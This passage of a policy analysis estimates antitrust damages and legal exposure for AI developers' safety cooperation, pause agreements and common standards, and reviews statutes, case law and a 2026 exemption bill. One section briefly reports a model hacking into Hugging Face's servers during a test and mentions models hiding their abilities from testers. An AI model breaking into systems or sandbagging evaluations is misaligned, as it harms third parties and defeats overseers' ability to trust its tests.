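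*Resellers* matter because federal law gives the claim to the direct purchaser. Amazon sells Claude through its cloud service and is a large investor in Anthropic. If a court treated Amazon as the direct purchaser, Amazon's customers could sue only under state law, and Amazon would have little desire to sue a company it partly owns. Some of the overcharge might then go unclaimed in federal court. This depends on the contracts, since a cloud company that only passes on orders may count as the developer's agent.

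*Rivals* have little reason to sue over a pause, because a developer that keeps working while the others stop gains customers. But if large companies agreed on a common standard with a test that only they could afford to run, and persuaded customers to avoid any model that had not undergone it, a small developer could argue that the standard had excluded it from the market.

AI companies already sue one another. Liedtke's *Musk sues Apple and OpenAI, accusing them of being 'monopolists'* (2025) describes a 2025 suit in which Musk accused the two companies of teaming up to thwart competition in AI. Apple has since settled, and the court refused to let OpenAI see the terms, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. That leaves SpaceXAI suing OpenAI in Texas while the two are co-defendants in California. Companies in that position will find it hard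 to agree on how to share a judgment.

*State attorneys general* avoid most of the obstacles that subscribers face, and some already have lawyers working on cases against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Altman in June 2026, though the case appears to concern child protection, not competition (Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026)). A state that has obtained a developer's internal documents for one case would find it easier to start another.

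### What each type of agreement could cost

Nobody has published estimates of these exposures, so the figures below all rest on assumptions, including that buyers spend $20 billion a year on the models an agreement affects.

If we also assume that a pause causes an average overcharge of 2 per cent for one year, the harm is $400 million, or $1.2 billion after trebling. In the model above, buyers lose this 2 per cent if competition would have added 12 per cent to the value of the service and the agreement slows that gain by a third. Other agreements give very different results.

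| Pause agreement (hypothetical) | Average overcharge | Harm | After trebling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows improvement by a third for one year | 2% | $400 million | $1.2 billion |
| The same, but customers notice no effect for the first six months | 0.5% | $100 million | $300 million |
| Stops improvement completely for one year | 6% | $1.2 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Slows improvement by a third for two years | 4% | $1.6 billion | $4.8 billion |

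The awards depend just as much on the assumption that the agreement affects $20 billion of purchases. The four defendants' combined AI sales are probably several times that each year. If the agreement affected $100 billion of purchases, every amount in the table would be five times as large, and the trebled award for the one-year slowdown would be $6 billion. But a class limited to individual subscribers would claim only for their own purchases. If those made up a quarter of the $20 billion, the trebled claim for the same slowdown would be $300 million.

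A common standard costs less, and its cost depends on what it requires. If testing adds 0.5 per cent to developers' costs, and they pass all of this on to buyers, a court that treats the increase as an overcharge would put the harm at $100 million a year, or $300 million after trebling. The developers would argue that customers received a better-tested product for the extra money, and a court that agreed might find no overcharge.

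The risk grows if the standard keeps a model off the market. If a developer with $8 billion of yearly sales fails the test and must hold back a new model for three months, and its customers lose 2 per cent of what they pay over that period, the harm is $40 million, or $120 million after trebling. The developers that passed would be jointly liable for that amount, although their own customers lost nothing.

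Sharing safety information may cause no measurable overcharge, because developers who exchange reports about how users get around their safeguards do not charge more or release less as a result. There would then be no damages to treble, but the developers would still have to pay for their defence, which averages $12 million under the earlier assumptions about early dismissal. If the companies also discussed prices or release dates, plaintiffs could claim an overcharge.

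The earlier decision formula, *s* × (*c* + *q* × *L*), combines these sums with the chance that somebody sues (*s*) and the chance of losing (*q*). The table applies it to a developer that pays the whole award. The chances are guesses, except for the high chance of a suit over a pause, which is based on subscribers suing within six days of Amodei's essay.

| | Sharing safety information | Common standard | Pause agreement |
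|---|---|---|---|
| Treble damages, *L* | None | $300 million | $1.2 billion |
| Cost of defence, *c* (assumed) | $12 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Chance of a suit, *s* (assumed) | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of losing, *q* (assumed) | Makes no difference | 5% | 20% |
| Expected cost with treble damages | $1.2 million | $13.5 million | $243 million |
| Expected cost with single damages | $1.2 million | $10.5 million | $99 million |

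Defence costs make up all of the expected cost of sharing information and two-thirds of the cost of a standard. The award makes up most of the expected cost only for the pause, and that estimate depends heavily on the chance of losing. A lawyer who expected a court to apply the per se rule might put that chance at 50 per cent, which would raise the expected cost to $567 million.

For a small developer, joint liability adds more to the expected cost than trebling does. If the signatories of the pause were certain to split any award in proportion to their sales, a company with a tenth of the sales would owe at most $120 million, and its expected cost would fall from $243 million to about $49 million.

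The table leaves out the plaintiffs' legal fees and state-law claims by customers of the companies that buy the models. It also leaves out the agreement's value to the developer, which may be large if a pause prevents an accident with the developer's own models.

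## Which legal tools reduce the exposure, and which parts of it?

Replacing treble with single damages would cut the estimated cost of joining a pause agreement from $243 million to $99 million. Congress has made that change for joint research, and other statutes remove antitrust liability altogether for particular kinds of cooperation. These tools fit testing and information sharing fairly well, but only one existing statute, written for national defence, might protect a pause that companies agree among themselves.

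### Single damages for joint research

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 to cover joint research, and later added joint production and standard setting. The Act changes a lawsuit in three ways:

1. Courts must judge a covered venture under the rule of reason, in claims under federal antitrust law and under similar state laws.
2. If the venture has notified the federal agencies, a winning plaintiff receives only single damages, with interest and legal fees. This limit also binds state attorneys general and people who sue under state law.
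3. A winning defendant can recover its legal fees, but only if the claim or the plaintiff's conduct of the suit was frivolous, unreasonable or in bad faith.

To notify, the members send the Justice Department and the FTC their names and the venture's purpose within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The government then publishes a short notice. No official has to approve the venture, so protection comes much faster than a business review letter does.

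The Act does not change discovery or joint liability. It is also less generous to defendants on interest than ordinary antitrust law, because interest under the Act normally runs from the date of the injury. On $400 million of harm, five years of interest at 4 per cent would add about $87 million, making the award $487 million instead of $1.2 billion.

Firms registered more than 900 research ventures under the Act between 1985 and 2003. Suits against notified ventures appear to be rare, and no prominent one has ended in damages. The Act may explain little of this, since research ventures seldom attracted suits before 1984 either.

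### Would a safety agreement qualify?

The Act would probably cover joint safety testing, because its definition of a joint venture includes experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks it would cover developers that design tests together or exchange technical benchmarks.

The main obstacle is that the rule-of-reason protection covers only making or performing a *contract*. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that formal contracts often don't suit AI research, where an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw may need to call a rival the same day. Its writers developed a proposal for a new exemption, so they have some reason to stress the gaps in existing law. A standing contract would answer much of their objection, because developers could sign one agreement to test models and report flaws, notify the antitrust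 agencies of it, and then let their engineers talk freely within its terms.

A common standard is harder to protect. The Act covers standards bodies that work openly, balance the interests involved, allow appeals and decide by consensus. A few leading developers writing a test among themselves would not qualify. Even when a qualifying body writes the standard, the damages limit protects only the body. Participating companies that stand to gain from the standard could still owe treble damages.

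Pause agreements fall outside the Act. It excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their own products, such as a joint delay of releases, and most agreements that restrict members' other research, such as a joint halt to training. These exclusions don't make a pause illegal, but a court can still apply the per se rule and must treble any damages.

Felstead suggests amending the Act to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review. Courts would then judge the pause under the rule of reason, and developers who lost would owe only single damages. But the developers would still have to show that their pause helped competition, so the amendment would reduce the damages more reliably than the chance of losing.

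Critics of such protection have a good example in the American carmakers, which agreed in 1955 to share patents on pollution controls. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had used the arrangement to delay the devices and had agreed that none would install them before the others. They settled without admitting this. A published notice of the venture would not have revealed the alleged understanding about delay, which was secret even though the patent agreement was public.

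### Exports and national defence

Under the Export Trading Company Act of 1982, the Commerce Department can certify joint export activities if the Justice Department agrees. Courts must then presume the certified conduct is lawful. A plaintiff who overcomes this presumption receives single damages with interest, and one who fails must pay the defendant's legal fees. These limits also apply to state antitrust claims.

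This is close to what a cautious general counsel would want, but the certificate covers only exports, and the activity must not substantially reduce competition inside the United States. Developers might use a certificate for common safety conditions on foreign sales, but they could not get one for a pause that kept a new model from American customers.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is more promising. It allows the executive branch to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies when conditions may threaten national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 for an agreement on distributing medical supplies during the pandemic.

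The section gives participants a defence against federal and state antitrust claims if they prove that they followed the agreement and the required procedures. They lose the defence if they acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

The procedures are demanding. A government official chairs the meetings at which companies develop an agreement, antitrust officials attend, and a full transcript is kept. The government announces the meetings in advance, and the public may attend unless the subject is sensitive. The attorney general must also find that the agreement's purpose could not be achieved by an arrangement with less anticompetitive effect.

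The government-mediated talks that Dario Amodei requested resemble this procedure. A court might still doubt whether an agreement to stop building models serves national defence, and nobody appears to have tested the question. The companies also cannot start the procedure themselves, and the present administration has dismissed their request for an exemption.

### The cybersecurity exemption

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies issued a cybersecurity policy statement to reassure them. Doubts remained, according to Just Security, and 20 months after the statement Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

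Under this Act, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging information about cyber threats, or helping one another against them, for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption also covers state antitrust law where that law is consistent with federal law. It does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts.

Only some AI safety information would qualify. Just Security mentions that, during a test, an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Information about that attack would probably qualify because it concerns a threat to a computer system, but a report that a model had hidden its abilities from testers probably would not.

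The exemption is also temporary. Congress let the Act lapse in the autumn of 2025 and then revived it. MeriTalk reported that the revival ran only until 30 January 2026. In June, Roll Call described the Act as current law and reported that political objections were holding up a long renewal. A draft AI bill would extend it through fiscal year 2035. A developer relying on the exemption would have to check that it had not lapsed again, but sharing done while it was in force remains protected.

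### Government orders and joint lobbying

A federal law that ordered a pause would protect developers best. Each would stop because the law required it, and a court could normally see this from the law's text, without discovery. A state could also order a pause, and courts generally protect companies that carry out a state's clear policy under its active supervision. But one state's order might not stop another state's attorney general from suing under that other state's law.

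Just Security cites an executive order that asks, but does not require, developers to allow a 30-day government review before they release new frontier models. Each company can comply on its own, but if several agreed with one another to allow 90 days, a plaintiff could call the agreement a limit on output.

Companies may also jointly ask the government to impose a pause. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not reach a railroad campaign for laws that would hurt truckers, even though the railroads wanted to weaken them as competitors. This petitioning immunity covers joint lobbying for an exemption or a mandatory halt, but not a joint halt in the meantime, as the lubricant importers in Puerto Rico found. A judge can admit evidence of lobbying to explain other conduct, so the *Buist* plaintiffs may be able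 to use the July statement even if signing it was lawful.

The immunity does not extend to private standards that governments later adopt. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a private association's model code, which many states and cities adopted as law. Some scientists worried that burning plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes. But the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by four votes. A jury awarded the plastic maker $3.8 million before trebling, and the Supreme Court denied the steel side immunity.

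One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a general antitrust exemption for AI because, in the expert's view, industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

### A bill for AI developers

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to protect some safety agreements. Members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House, which AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists with nine co-sponsors. The text, U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), exempts two kinds of conduct:

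- Companies could exchange information or assistance about serious AI security risks.
- They could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice of the danger and the planned restriction. They would not have to wait for approval.

The listed risks include weapons development, damage to critical infrastructure, the loss of human control over AI, and theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, but not harm to young users.

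The exemption uses the cybersecurity Act's definition of antitrust law, so it would also apply to state antitrust claims. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop a protected agreement, but it would have to show that the agreement was likely to increase the risks overall.

The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so a company under suit would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct had any other purpose. Plaintiffs would demand internal messages about motives, so discovery would remain expensive. They could also quote Amodei's remark about commercial advantage. A company that failed to prove the defence would face treble damages and joint liability in full.

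In the pause example, suppose the bill cut the chance of losing from 20 to 5 per cent, with every other assumption unchanged. The expected cost would fall from $243 million to

0.9 × ($30 million + 0.05 × $1.2 billion) = $81 million.

If the lawyers put the chance of proving an exclusive safety purpose at only 15 per cent, the exposure would be $189 million. Detrebling alone would reduce it further, to $99 million.

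The sponsors had already tried to put an exemption in the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow one. The Senate amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 13 July would have let the attorney general remove the protection by deciding that the companies lacked good faith or were unreasonably harming competition. The later bill is safer for companies because it leaves these disputes to a court. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

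Critics have good reason to object to the secrecy in the Schiff–Banks bill. The cooperative research Act requires a published notice, but the bill would keep notices of a pause from the public. The Justice Department could use them only to seek a court order. Customers might not learn that a model was late because its maker had agreed with rivals to delay it.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a notice might describe a weakness that attackers could use. Congress could withhold the technical details and still publish the companies' names, the products affected and the length of the pause. ProMarket similarly warned that a coalition of companies defending against powerful AI models could become a front for an illegal cartel, and suggested business review letters as a safeguard.

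The agencies could help with narrower forms of cooperation while Congress decides. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, asked them to declare that they would not ordinarily challenge research ventures or technical safety standards. He would deny this protection to companies that used safety as a pretext for a cartel.

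### What each tool changes

Some tools cap the award, while others defeat the claim if the company meets their conditions.

| Tool | Trebling | Joint liability | Defendant's legal fees if it wins | Discovery | Private suits | State suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative research Act, after notification | Removed, but interest added | Unchanged | Recoverable only after a frivolous or similar claim | Unchanged | Allowed | Allowed, with single damages |
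| Export certificate | Removed, but interest added | Unchanged | Recoverable | Probably narrower | Allowed, but harder to win | Same limits |
| Section 708 agreement | No damages if the defence succeeds | None if the defence succeeds | Not recoverable | Narrower, thanks to the official record | Defence available | Defence available |
| Cybersecurity exemption | No damages for covered sharing | None for covered sharing | Not recoverable | Possible dispute over purpose | Exempt | Mostly exempt |
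| Schiff–Banks bill | No damages if the defence succeeds | None if the defence succeeds | Not recoverable | Extensive dispute over purpose | Defence available | Defence available |
| Federal order to pause | No damages for obeying | None for obeying | Not recoverable | Little | Barred | Probably barred |
| Petitioning immunity | No damages for lobbying | None for lobbying | Usually not recoverable | Often little | Barred | Usually barred |
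| Business review letter | Unchanged | Unchanged | Not recoverable | Unchanged | Allowed | Allowed |

### Changing the remedy alone

Congress could also leave the law on agreements as it is and change only who pays what after a lawsuit. It could limit plaintiffs to single damages when competitors have disclosed their agreement, adopt the claim reduction the Modernization Commission recommended, or make losing plaintiffs pay defendants' legal fees.

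The next table applies these reforms to a developer with a tenth of the affected sales, using the earlier assumptions about each type of agreement. The row for claim reduction assumes that the other developers have settled, and the rows without it assume that this developer pays the whole award.

| Expected cost of signing | Sharing safety information | Common standard | Pause agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
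| Present law | $1.2 million | $13.5 million | $243 million |
| Single damages | $1.2 million | $10.5 million | $99 million |
| Claim reduction | $1.2 million | $9.5 million | $49 million |
| Fees for winning defendants | Nothing | $5 million | $221 million |
| All three | Nothing | $0.6 million | $13 million |

Claim reduction helps this developer most if it is sued over a pause, while recovering its legal fees helps most if it is sued over information sharing or standards, where it would probably win. The fee figures are too optimistic, however, because four chatbot subscribers could not repay a $30 million defence. Congress would have to make their law firms pay instead, and those firms would then turn down some good cases as well as bad ones. The cooperative research Act's narrower fee rule avoids most of this harm, but a defendant that defeats a reasonable claim recovers nothing under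 it.

Limiting single damages to disclosed agreements would keep treble damages for secret ones. The carmakers' case suggests limiting single damages further, to the terms the companies disclosed, so that any secret understanding about prices or release dates would still be subject to treble damages.

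## Is it the damages, the law itself or something else that holds AI developers back?

Single damages and claim reduction would lead to more safety agreements only if fear of a large award keeps developers from signing them. A direct test would limit a losing firm's liability to single damages on its own share of the harm, without changing which agreements are legal, and see whether developers sign an agreement that they refuse today. Nobody can run this experiment, so the evidence has to come from court decisions and from the risks that developers have accepted or avoided.

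### A general counsel's reasons to refuse

The most direct case for blaming the damages is the general counsel's dilemma Felstead described in June 2026, in which the prospect of years of litigation deters a developer even from an agreement it could defend. Felstead thinks some pauses might be defensible. A judge might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a test, because the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developers.

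The *Buist* subscribers have since confirmed part of the argument by suing within six days over an agreement nobody had signed. A lawyer who warned in June that a pause would bring a class action judged the risk well.

However, smaller damages would remove only some of the costs of a lawsuit. In the earlier pause example, trebling accounted for $144 million of the $243 million expected cost of signing, the untrebled award for $72 million and the legal defence for $27 million. For the other two types of agreement, the defence was most or all of the cost. A general counsel who worries more about years of litigation than about the verdict would give much the same advice if damages were not trebled.

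Felstead also sees obstacles to a pause other than fear of litigation. He ends the article by saying that even if developers could verify one another's compliance, Anthropic's lawyers "may have good reason to advise against it" under current law. If a pause is illegal, that advice does not deter lawful cooperation.

### The engineers who said competition was dangerous

The closest precedent is the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen one of them, so clients could not compare prices first. If the client and the chosen engineer then could not agree on a price, the client had to drop that engineer and start again with another.

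The Justice Department sued for a court order in 1972. The society admitted that it had the rule and defended it as a safety measure. It argued that engineers who had to underbid one another would spend less time on their designs, and that buildings and bridges might fail as a result. Felstead quotes its claim that price competition would be "dangerous to the public health, safety, and welfare."

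The trial judge rejected this defence without deciding whether it was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that its truth did not matter. The Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had already decided that competition gives buyers better products as well as lower prices, so a court applying the rule of reason asks only how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good in a particular trade. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

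Every justice who took part thought the ban was illegal. Harry Blackmun and William Rehnquist wanted to leave professions more room for ethical rules that somewhat restrain competition, but they also thought this ban went too far.

AI developers who agreed to a pause would need almost the same defence as the engineers. Stronger proof of the danger would not help them, because a court following the engineers' case would not weigh it. Persuading the court to apply the rule of reason might not help much either, since the engineers' safety defence would have failed under that test too.

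The developers could point to some differences from the engineers' case. The engineers' rule covered every project, however small, while a pause could be limited to models that had failed a particular test. Public authorities also inspect buildings, whereas Anthropic says no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when an AI model is too dangerous. Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, concedes that a sufficiently powerful threat might overcome the courts' usual hostility to such agreements (Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*). But a company's lawyers can hardly advise it to sign in the hope that a judge will find the threat serious enough.

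The engineers' case involved no damages. The government sought and won a court order, which was enough to end the rule. If a pause agreement is illegal in the same way, cutting damages by two-thirds would make breaking the law cheaper but would not make the pause lawful.

Even without penalties, the prohibition would also undermine a pause, because courts will not enforce a promise that the Sherman Act forbids. If one developer quietly resumed training, the others could not hold it to the contract. A pause depends on each developer's confidence that the others have stopped, and an unenforceable contract gives them little assurance.

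### How far can a common standard go?

The law treats standards much more leniently than plain agreements to restrain innovation. Hovenkamp thinks such an agreement among developers is "unlikely to work," because profit-maximizing companies cannot be trusted to choose the right amount of innovation. But some 600 private organisations set standards in the United States, and courts have long tolerated them. Courts now judge a genuine standards body under the rule of reason, although in the 1960s the Supreme Court came close to treating private safety standards as illegal per se.

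In *Eliason*, a maker of commercial refrigerators challenged a sanitation body that had refused to approve its design. The appeals court sided with the body. To win, the maker had to show that the body discriminated against it in favour of its competitors, or that the whole arrangement was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable."

According to Hovenkamp, members of a properly run standards body may agree not to use or release a product that the body has identified as unsafe. If the leading AI developers belonged to such a body, and each promised not to release a model that failed its tests, their agreement would have many of the effects of a pause. The legal dispute would then be about whether the tests were fair, not whether rivals may agree to stop.

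Hovenkamp's view is more optimistic than Felstead's, and a court would probably examine the details closely. A body that covers the whole industry usually has market power, so it cannot rely on the defence that wins most rule-of-reason cases. Its procedures also have to keep members from using it against their rivals. The steel conduit makers did not meet that requirement, and neither did the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in *Hydrolevel*, where members who competed with a valve maker used false statements to get its valve disapproved. The Supreme Court found a basis for antitrust liability. Four developers meeting privately to write a test would be taking the same risk, and a halt to training would be harder to defend because it is not a standard for a finished product.

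### What did the Chamber's experts think?

The antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel could choose between the position that existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a disguised cartel and the position that firms need an exemption or guidance. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance.

Their reasons varied. One accepted that going without an exemption "risks chilling procompetitive conduct due to fear of legal risk," but saw little reason to add special exceptions to the law and suggested a standards body instead. Another preferred that the government regulate AI in advance, because the major developers had already shown that they do not act on the right incentives. A third thought a business review letter would suit the problem well, but wished they had more confidence in today's agencies. At least one would accept an exemption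 for explicit coordination.

The Chamber gives no count of the answers. It asked the experts what the law should be, not what stops developers from signing, and neither of its two options mentioned damages. Still, most of these lawyers and economists seem to think the rule of reason leaves room for narrow safety work. If they are right, developers who avoid such work don't do so because the law forbids it.

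### Safety or profit?

Some critics think AI developers are not being held back from anything worthwhile. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson distrusts companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argues that new rules protect established companies by making it harder for newcomers to enter, and that an exemption would then spare those companies from competing with one another. Ferguson presented this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

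Hanley and Rao's plan for structuring safety talks implies that the companies could hold them without an exemption. Yildirim (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that suspicion of the companies' motives was already widespread in mid-September.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed to slow down. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and claimed a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position could benefit from a slowdown that preserved the current ranking.

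The critics' account and the race between developers lead to opposite predictions about the effect of smaller damages. If Ferguson is right, a joint slowdown would bring the developers a large private gain, so they would sign an agreement once the damages fell. The present damages would then be deterring what antitrust law is meant to deter. If the race is the obstacle, smaller damages would not lead to an agreement. Felstead cites work by the philosopher Amanda Askell and others that describes the race as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each expects to gain more by defecting.

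The market leader might profit from a slowdown that bound every serious rival but lose badly from one that left out a strong rival. Anthropic has said that a developer pausing alone would only "change who the front-runner is." It wants several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others have stopped. The four defendants in *Buist* are all American, so a contract among them could not meet these requirements even if Congress gave them complete immunity.

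### What the developers have done so far

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), divides its proposals into steps much as a cautious lawyer might. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this immediately and on its own. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support." The last step is for governments.

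Anthropic immediately took the steps that needed no agreement with other developers, and asked for help with those that did. This is decent evidence that antitrust law affects what the company will promise, but it is equally consistent with a fear of damages and a belief that the agreement would be illegal. The developers have publicly asked for a waiver or an exemption, not for smaller damages. An exemption would remove both problems, so these requests do not show which one worries them.

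OpenAI was bolder, at least in public, and said that its safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind does not require an antitrust exemption, according to IT之家's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview with Bloomberg. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared the work to aviation, where companies have long helped one another improve safety.

The remarks show that treble damages do not stop every safety agreement, because some of the companies that plaintiffs would most want to sue were cooperating while fully exposed to such damages. However, only OpenAI had confirmed the work, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes it only as steps to address safety issues with OpenAI's top competitors. If the steps were mostly exchanges of test results, the companies took a small legal risk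 for a modest benefit, and even someone who thinks treble damages strongly deter cooperation might have expected them to go ahead. Nothing public shows that they had agreed to limit how fast they develop models.

None of the three companies appears to have said whether the talks stopped, narrowed or continued after the subscribers sued on 18 September. Their silence proves little, because the complaint consists largely of executives' own words and lawyers would now tell them to say less. If the companies' lawyers ended a lawful exchange of safety information that week, it would be the best example yet of a chilling effect in AI.

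*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI can be left to improve itself, and pace development at the frontier. It also describes steps that Anthropic has taken alone, including a 14-day version of the speed limit on AI that builds its own successor. That limit already applies inside the company, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Legislation and unilateral commitments are the two routes that carry almost no antitrust risk.

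This does not seem to be a retreat under legal pressure, because the September essay had already combined a unilateral step with a call for government support six days before anyone sued. In the sequel, Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," for reasons unrelated to antitrust. He does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So the chief executive who has argued most publicly for slowing down would apparently decline a full halt even if it were legal, though the law may still be an obstacle to a slower pace.

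Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Amodei's hope that careful companies will lead the others to be more careful. He argues that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which makes its rivals race too. If that is right, some of the pressure that keeps developers from slowing down comes from Anthropic, the developer that most wants them to slow down.

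### The books that Anthropic copied

AI developers sometimes take large legal risks. Anthropic downloaded books from pirate libraries, and three authors sued it for copyright infringement in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on copyrighted books was fair use (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025)). But he also ruled that Anthropic "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library," and that part of the case could go to trial (Fortune (2025)).

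By August Anthropic was facing possible damages in the billions. Judge Alsup refused to delay the trial, partly because nobody had explained why the company kept all the pirated copies after it had switched to buying and scanning books (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* (2025)). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each work, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that represented the authors, calls it the largest known settlement of an American copyright case (*Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*).

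The two figures imply about 500,000 works. American copyright law sets damages of at least $750 per work in an ordinary case and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, so the worst outcome for Anthropic was about $75 billion, compared with the trebled award of $1.2 billion in the pause example. Anthropic still did not buy its books from the start, which suggests that the size of a possible judgment is not enough on its own to deter AI developers.

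One explanation is that books make models better, and a company that expects a large gain will tolerate a large risk. That fits the decision model, in which a safety agreement is easy to deter because its private gain is small. Another possible explanation is that nobody calculated the risk. A young company's engineers can download files without asking a lawyer, so Anthropic may never have consciously accepted a $75 billion risk.

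The copyright and antitrust risks differ in other ways too. Anthropic could copy books without anyone else's consent, while a safety agreement needs the consent of several companies, and the most cautious general counsel among them can block it. Anthropic owed money only for its own copying, whereas each member of an illegal agreement is liable for damages on the whole group's sales. Fair use protected the most valuable part of what Anthropic did, but a developer that signs an agreement to pause has no equivalent defence, and a court can order it to end the agreement as well as pay damages. The comparison is therefore good evidence that developers will take serious legal risks for something they value, but weak evidence of how they would respond if rivals asked them to share such a risk.

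OpenAI's deal with Microsoft is a closer comparison because it involves antitrust law. Plaintiffs have accused the two companies of restricting the output of OpenAI's products and putting a floor under ChatGPT's prices, and both companies asked the court to dismiss the claims (MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI move to dismiss US antitrust claims*). Plaintiffs would also allege restricted output against a pause, with the same treble damages and joint liability. OpenAI accepted the deal because it badly needed computing power and money. But Microsoft was mainly its supplier and investor, and courts treat such deals more leniently than agreements between direct competitors, so the lawyers on both sides probably saw much better odds of winning in court than a pause would offer.

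### Would they sign if each owed only its share?

The earlier assumptions about each type of agreement allow a rough answer. The first row of the table gives a developer's expected cost of signing if it has to pay the whole trebled award. The other rows apply the test, with single damages on the developer's own sales only.

| Expected cost of signing | Sharing safety information | Common standard | Pause agreement |
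|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | $1.2 million | $13.5 million | $243 million |
| Under the test, with a tenth of the sales | $1.2 million | $9.2 million | $34 million |
| Under the test, with half of the sales | $1.2 million | $9.8 million | $63 million |

Developers' liability for sharing safety information is the same with or without treble damages, because there is no overcharge to multiply. They already share such information, so they would sign an agreement to do it, and damages were never the main obstacle. Where they hold back, the likelier reasons are the cost of defending a suit, uncertainty about the legal limits, and a wish to keep secrets from rivals. Clearer guidance could reduce the uncertainty, but it would not make developers more willing to share secrets.

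For a *common standard*, the test changes a small developer's decision only if the developer would gain between $9.2 million and $13.5 million from signing, and most developers would probably fall outside that range. The range widens if the standard can keep a model off the market and lawyers put the chance of losing at 20 per cent instead of 5, because the expected cost would then be $27 million under present law and $9.6 million under the test. Smaller damages might therefore bring a few cautious companies into a strict standard, though a well-run standards body would help them more by lowering the chance of losing. No developer is known to have refused to join such a body because of the damages.

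On paper, the damages matter more for a *pause agreement* than for anything else. A small developer that would gain $100 million from a pause would refuse to sign today but would sign under the test. If its lawyers put the chance of losing at 50 per cent, the test reduces the expected cost by even more, from $567 million to $45 million.

In practice, reducing the damages would probably not be enough to get AI developers to agree to a halt. The agreement would still be illegal, the Justice Department or a customer could still ask a court to end it, and no signatory could enforce it. A board would have to announce publicly that it was doing something its own lawyers thought was illegal. Foreign rivals would not have signed. The available statements also suggest that at least one leading developer does not want a complete halt, regardless of the damages.

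The developers most likely to sign under the test are those that would make money from the pause. Suppose a company has half of the affected sales and saves $200 million by improving its models more slowly. Today its expected cost is $243 million if it has to pay the whole award, so it stays out. Under the test its expected cost falls to $63 million and it comes out $137 million ahead, while its customers lose $200 million. A company that gains $200 million because the pause prevents an accident with its own models would make the same calculation. With smaller damages both companies would sign, and a court could not use the size of the award to tell the two agreements apart.
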